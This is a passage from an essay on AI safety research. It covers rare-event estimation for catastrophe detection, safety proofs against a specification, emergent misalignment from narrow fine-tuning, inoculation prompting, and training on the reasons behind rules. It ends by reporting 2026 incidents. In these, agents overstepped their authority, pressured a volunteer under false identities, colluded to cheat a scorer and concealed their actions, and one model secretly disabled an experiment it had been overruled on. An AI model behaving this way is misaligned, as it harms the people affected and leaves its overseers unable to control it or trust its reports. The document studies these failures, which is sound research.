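*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work on trained transformers, using a method that searches internal states instead of texts. It still covers only single tokens, whereas manipulating someone takes many messages.

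### Competing with sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, which it set out in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a catastrophe detector raises an alarm only when three conditions hold, each of which holds in one case in a million. If the structure of the network and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing an alarm directly would take about 10^18. Loosemore's argument about weak constraints also multiplies small probabilities, but here the independence has to be established by analysing the network.

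The *matching sampling principle* states that for every type of network, there is an estimator whose average squared error is no larger than that of sampling when both have the time it takes to run the network on N inputs. For each network, the estimator also receives an explanation at most about as long as the network's own description.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term the centre has not fully defined. Roughly, it must never assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. If there are 2^n possible inputs, a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n, because the 100 results are not evidence about the other inputs until someone finds a structural reason for the pattern. This rule removes the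 inference from familiar to unfamiliar cases that makes statistical guarantees fail on novel ones.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for simple layered networks with random weights. Their method runs no inputs through the network:

1. Start with the known distribution of inputs, a standard bell curve for each.
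2. Calculate approximate averages and correlations for the first layer's activations, including correlations among three or more at once.
3. Use these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer, and continue to the output.

They prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, this takes less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers a restricted class of networks, but experiments with more standard networks gave similar results. At a width of 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

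The method did especially well on rare events. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, its typical error was below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much computation would usually have missed such events.

### From random networks to trained ones

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so these results do not yet apply to a network that has learned "forcing". Training creates structure that the estimator needs information about. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the training worked, but slightly less efficiently than the ordinary method. They suspect that the estimates became less accurate as the network stopped being random. As of 2025, the centre had made substantial progress on networks with one hidden layer where only the last set of weights is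 trained, but had not solved the problem.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center admits that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. He thinks continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

There may also be a limit to what anyone can learn from a network's finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. The weights of a network scrambled this way would still contain the reason for its behaviour, but nobody could extract it. The centre therefore plans to watch the whole training process and record each piece of structure as it forms.

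Christiano returned to lead the centre in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he sees a less than 50 per cent chance that finding explanations for networks is not much harder than training them. Overall, he gives the centre about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He notes that nobody can yet analyse GPT-5.6's weights to predict how often it will solve simple random maths problems, so people have to run it and count.

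### Two objections

If an explanation is as large as the network, no person can read it. The centre accepts this and wants a program to turn the explanation into an estimate. People would then have to trust the estimator and the process that found the explanation. In the version of the principle meant for trained networks, the estimator does not check that the explanation is true. The centre replies that this check would be unnecessary if the whole procedure were proved accurate. If finding the explanation takes as long as training, the total time doubles, which the centre considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

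Proving that the estimator is accurate on average may not be enough if engineers then train the network to lower its estimated risk. Training could lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors, so the estimator also has to stay accurate under this optimization.

The other objection is that a probability requires a distribution over inputs. An estimate based on ordinary plans has the same weakness as the i.i.d. guarantees, however precise it is. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give every input the system could meet in use at least a tiny probability. If messages consist of 100 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, each message has a probability of about 10^−470. To rule out even one dangerous message, the estimated risk would have to be reliably below that figure. A distribution closer to real messages would help, but engineers would have to choose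 one that still covers kinds of manipulation they haven't imagined.

Such a wide distribution also contains many nonsensical inputs, which might make a safe system do something that looks bad. Wu and Hilton therefore want a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by accident. Such a definition is easier to write for a coup than for manipulation, since a system can produce one misleading sentence by accident.

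The centre's researcher suggests learning the distribution of real inputs from samples. He argues that this is safer than judging a network by samples, because training may have shaped the network to fool people, while nature has not been shaped to do so. This argument works for weather data or homework questions, but not for plans that an AI planner writes, because the planner may have selected them to get past the learned concept.

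### Proof against a specification

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want assurance that does not depend on inputs being typical. In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. They compare this to engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

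A proof for all inputs would cover novel edge cases, and a planner could not find an exception however long it searched. But the proof holds only relative to the world model. For the messages to the lonely man, the model has to predict what he will believe after reading them and what he will then do. If it leaves out the effect of words on beliefs, the verifier can prove a harmful plan harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible.

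The specification is at least as difficult. To require that a system never harm anyone, engineers need formal definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general, and suggest that engineers could use several specifications or learn them. But a learned specification of harm is a learned concept, and it could turn out to be the physical-force rule. A verifier with a perfect world model could then correctly prove that the messages comply. Requiring a plan to satisfy several specifications helps only if at least one of them covers deceit.

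The centre's estimates also depend on a learned concept, because they need a program that decides which outputs count as catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* suggests building this program from a group of language models that investigate each output carefully, but acknowledges that a more intelligent system could fool them. Even if no system fools them, the result estimates how often these models would classify an output as manipulation, so it can be only as accurate as their concept of manipulation.

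The centre has also considered a check that needs no definition of manipulation. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* would raise an alarm when a network's output looks good for a different reason than in training. It might catch a plan that a reviewer approves only because its explanation misled her. But a network that has learned the physical-force rule clears the messages because they involve no force, which is the same reason it cleared honest offers in training, so there would be no alarm. The idea remains undeveloped, and nobody has yet stated it as a precise conjecture.

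## How language models extend concepts that involve values

Nobody can yet tell from a language model's weights how it will extend the concept of "forcing" to a new kind of case. Researchers can instead train a model on one narrow kind of example and see what else changes. Since 2025, many have done this with examples that involve harm, deceit or taste. These experiments measure a model's behavior, so they show only indirectly which concepts it has. For example, a model that starts to give harmful advice may have lost its concept of harm, or it may be using that concept to choose the advice.

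### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming examples. In each example, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new programming tasks. But its answers to questions unrelated to programming also changed. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20 per cent of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning harmful or hostile to people, while the original model gave no such answers. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the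 rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

The researchers picked the questions, and a language model graded the answers, so these figures do not measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The comparison with control models is more informative. Models trained in the same way on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did models trained on examples in which the user had asked for the same insecure code, for instance for educational purposes, so learning to write that code cannot be enough to cause the change. A third group of models, trained to comply with harmful requests, did comply but were not broadly hostile, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the change depends on the apparent intent behind the code.

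They also found the effect in a model that had never been trained to be helpful or harmless, so it is not just damage to that training. It also appeared after training on lists of numbers. To make the lists, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to be evil and asked it to continue number sequences, which often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned on the sequences. The resulting model gave the most misaligned answers when the questions had the same format as its training data. Similarly, some insecure-code models that had seemed normal in conversation showed misalignment when asked to answer as Python code. Engineers who test a model only in conversation could therefore miss a change that shows up in other formats.

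### Why the change spreads

One explanation is that fine-tuning is a kind of inference about what sort of assistant is answering. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one that the assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious. A well-meaning assistant leaves an unmentioned flaw in 1 per cent of its code, and a malicious one in 50 per cent. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after four of them malice is about six times as likely as good intentions. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds would not change. This would explain the control experiment with educational requests.

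Fine-tuning is not literally inference of this kind. The calculation also leaves out a third possibility, that the assistant means well but writes bad code. This narrower description fits all 6,000 examples as well as malice does, but training apparently moved GPT-4o part of the way towards the broader description, malice.

Some evidence from inside the networks fits this explanation. Betley and colleagues review studies that found features which raise or lower the rate of misaligned answers. Training on insecure code strengthened one of these, which its discoverers call a "toxic persona" feature, and it then became active on questions unrelated to code.

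Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the explanation by changing only how the training data described the assistant. They put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for testing. The models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. A sentence about subtle errors in the assistant's code also reduced misaligned answers, but a similarly worded sentence that didn't mention errors did not.

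Tan and colleagues found the same effect in a harmless case, where they trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included an instruction always to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's default behavior less.

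Inoculation seems to change when a model shows a behaviour, without removing its ability to do so. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model could still show broad misalignment when told that it writes insecure code, even though the prompt did not ask for misaligned behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model into an internal state closer to its state during inoculated training. That study covers only two behaviours and shows a correlation. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a related pattern across four behaviours, in which what a model learns spreads less widely when the training context is further from the model's default character.

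### Evidence for shared concepts

GPT-4o gave bad advice about medicine, marriage and government, including a recommendation to hire a hitman, after being fine-tuned only on code with hidden flaws. No training label linked hiding a flaw in a program to any of these subjects, so the model must already have connected them through something like the concept of harm. A model without such a concept might have become erratic, but we would have no reason to expect it to become harmful in so many areas at once. This behavior, called emergent misalignment, is therefore some evidence that the model has a broad concept of harm, even though it acts badly.

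Loosemore expected links of this kind between manipulation, deception and harm. The insecure-code models also became more willing to deceive, which suggests that changing one of these tendencies can change the others. If improving one can also improve the others, a model that learns to avoid face-to-face deceit might also avoid sending the lonely man deceitful messages, even if its training data included no examples of deceit by text.

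Models also generalise along other familiar categories. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley, Cocola and others trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century. The model then behaved in general as if it were living in that century, a kind of result they called "weird generalization". The rule "use old names for birds" fits the data, but the model generalised to a broader category that people also recognise.

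### Evidence against relying on them

In each of these experiments, the examples fitted both a narrow rule and a broad one, and the model partly adopted the broad one although nobody had asked it to. Shared concepts do not help engineers much if they cannot tell which one their examples will activate. Someone who trains a model to treat threats as forcing may be teaching it to respect people's choices, to obey its employer, or to avoid anything a reviewer would notice. People recognise all three categories, but whether the model treats the messages to the lonely man as forcing depends on which one it learned.

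Models sometimes make connections that people would not. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The examples were harmless, yet the model became misaligned on unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. The instruction about a malicious assistant reduced the misalignment here too, so the model may have associated odd taste with bad character, an extension of "harmful" that few people would want. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports a similar problem in politics, where narrow and factually defensible training data led to extreme answers on topics absent from the data.

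The direction of the effect can also depend on incidental details of training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took snapshots of a model at different points in pre-training and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some snapshots became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pre-training progressed. This suggests that learners do not reliably converge on one way of connecting bad code with bad character.

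*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people can foresee such effects. It describes an automatic search for data sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated area. The search found 6,575 of them, covering eight behaviours such as recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers then read 64 data sets, some more surprising than others, and tried to identify a behaviour that each would cause. They were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. A leading language model was right in 86 per cent.

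The search selected data sets for their hidden effects, so researchers might do better with typical ones. But such effects also occur without a search. According to Ye and colleagues, a set of business-skills data turned out, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to have made the model more dishonest. The 86 per cent figure offers some hope for checking data before training, although larger models were not reliably better at the task. Many of the data sets also affected models of other sizes and from other developers, even though the search had used a single small model. Different learners evidently share some ways of generalising, and some of these may be unwanted.

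### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Older research started from the hopeful reading. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. The strong model could copy the weak one's mistakes, or it could use the labels as a hint about a concept it already had. They measured how far this training raised performance from the weak model's level towards that of a strong model trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model scores 60 per cent, and the strong model scores 75 when trained on the weak model's labels and 80 when trained on correct ones, the training has closed 15 points of a 20-point gap, or three quarters of it.

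Strong models generally did better than their weak supervisors but worse than when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues called this *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They also warned that human errors might be easier for a future model to imitate than a weak model's errors. A strong model could then learn the human simulator's concept instead of the intended one. More recent experiments give the model reasons as well as labels to reduce the ambiguity.

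### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, use a small example to show how explanations can determine which of two concepts a model learns from data that fit both. They fine-tuned two models on the same preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect valuing either affordable things or American things. Before the fine-tuning, one model was trained on many documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for America. After the fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions.

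The cheese data don't distinguish between the two concepts, so the documents must determine which one the model learns. They act as a prior that the designers wrote in ordinary prose. In the choice-and-force example, the documents could explain that forcing someone is wrong because it bypasses the person's own judgement. This explanation would favour a concept that includes deceit over a rule about physical force alone. The approach works only if the model understands "a person's own judgement" as the engineers do, but that phrase may cover new cases better than any list of examples.

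Li and colleagues also tested how models act. In their simulation, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. They trained the models on documents about a set of principles and then on short conversations in which an assistant followed those principles. None of the conversations involved using tools or acting alone. Harmful behaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning, but not on the documents, reduced it only to 48 and 14 per cent.

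The test situation was new in form, but its subject was not entirely new because the principles specifically discussed self-preservation and the fear of being shut down. The result is therefore better evidence that a model can apply a principle from conversation when it acts than that it can apply the principle to a wrong nobody has described. With enough training data, the method based on reasoning also caught up in one of the two models.

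In a further experiment, Li and colleagues compared different ways of writing the same five rules. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify a harmful action. One model did this in 20 per cent of cases when trained on the bare rules, 12 per cent when the documents added detailed sub-rules, and 2 per cent when they instead explained the reasons for the rules. Both additions made harmful behaviour less common overall.

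*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from Anthropic. The researchers tried to stop the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in simulated dilemmas. Training it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

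They then tried examples in which a user, not the AI, faces the dilemma and asks for advice. These were much less like the test, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of explained dilemmas. The quality of the reasons mattered a great deal. In one step of preparing the advice data, a model rewrote each response to match Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

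Kutasov and colleagues also give an example of a misleading test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero, but Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas similar to the test. In situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Other researchers report gains on principles the model did not see in training. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a model to make its stated principles agree with its behaviour also improved agreement for new principles and new types of request. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports fewer serious violations of new principles, including in unfamiliar subject areas. Together with the two Anthropic studies, this is the most encouraging evidence so far that language models can extend concepts that involve values in an intended direction. The tests use a limited set of scenarios, so the evidence does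 not yet cover search pressure, a limit that Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge in their own results.

They also found signs that a model can learn a concept, such as how Claude ought to behave, without always applying it to itself. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about Claude's principles, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they think.

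### Agents that exceeded their authority

"Authorised" is a value-laden concept that AI agents now have to apply. It depends on what the people in charge would accept, which they seldom write down in full.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of their 43 runs, and those based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of their 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

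AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. These facts make it more plausible that some agents misjudged what AISI would allow. But other agents overstepped even when they had the correct instructions. When someone publicly challenged one agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests it could predict people's objections. AISI cannot say when the agents understood that their actions were real. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left.

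In the same month, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, communicated through an unsanctioned channel. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat, and they then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the results. At least one agent refused to take part and described another agent's behaviour as malicious, so some of the agents could recognise the problem.

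AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations with no real targets. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it attacked even after the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The model may have suspected that the targets were not real, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off.

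In September, OpenAI shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to stop before finishing a task, but more likely to continue without asking permission. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause.

### Misunderstanding, disregard and incentives

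An agent that exceeds its authority may misunderstand what "authorised" covers, or it may understand and proceed anyway. Training can produce either result. Suppose an agent in training meets an obstacle it could bypass without permission. If it asks for permission, nobody replies and it scores 0. If it proceeds, it scores 1, unless a checker catches it, in which case it scores −5. With a 1 in 20 chance of being caught, proceeding scores 0.70 on average, so training favours it. Asking scores better only if the checker catches more than one violation in six. The agent could adapt to these rewards by learning a looser concept of "authorised" or by learning to ignore the correct one.

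The Astra simulations are the clearest case of disregard because the instructions defined the scope and the agent sometimes acknowledged leaving it. Even there, the justification that "nobody explicitly forbade it" could reflect a different idea of what authorisation requires. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' long effort to satisfy the scorer suggests that incentives drove their behaviour, and one agent's refusal makes it less likely that they simply lacked the concept. Training that rewarded finished tasks too heavily could also explain why GPT-6.1 Astra was both more persistent and worse at staying within scope, but that remains a guess until OpenAI reports the cause. AISI's July incident is the hardest to classify because the agents had incomplete and sometimes wrong instructions.

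Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty with simulated workplaces in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They look at what a model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how it behaved in similar runs. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and was told the decision was final. It reasoned that open resistance would fail, and secretly disabled the experiment. It intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because the model understood the decision and chose to conceal its response.

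A case of fraud is less clear. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder use a notice to hide a suspicious payment from investors, but refused to falsify the minutes of a board meeting. It never mentioned fraud while helping. In a similar run, it recognised that the same notice would mislead investors and refused to send it. The model therefore has a concept that covers the case, but may not have applied it in the first run. Lynch and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted, and that they deliberately searched for scenarios that produce failures.

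Planned experiments could separate the explanations better. Suppose an agent oversteps in 40 of 200 simulated runs. Engineers could show each of the 40 actions, with the original instructions, to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether the action was authorised. If the copy calls 38 of them unauthorised, the model probably has the concept. If it approves 30, the concept is probably wrong. A human simulator, which only predicts what human reviewers would say, could also pass this test, so the test should include actions that reviewers tend to misjudge until they learn all the facts.

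The engineers could then state the limits in half of the runs. A large drop in violations in those runs would suggest that the agent had been missing information about what people wanted. The engineers could also compare tasks that have a permitted solution with similar tasks that have none. If the agent understands the limits in both but breaks them mainly when it cannot succeed within them, pressure to finish is the likelier cause.

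To find out whether training created that pressure, researchers would need copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Each copy would classify the same actions and then act in the same simulations. If later copies still classify the actions accurately but behave worse, training has weakened the connection between the concept and the model's choices. If their classifications also get worse, training has changed the concept. Repeating a stage of training with a higher penalty for overstepping, or with someone who answers requests for permission, would show whether the rewards were responsible.
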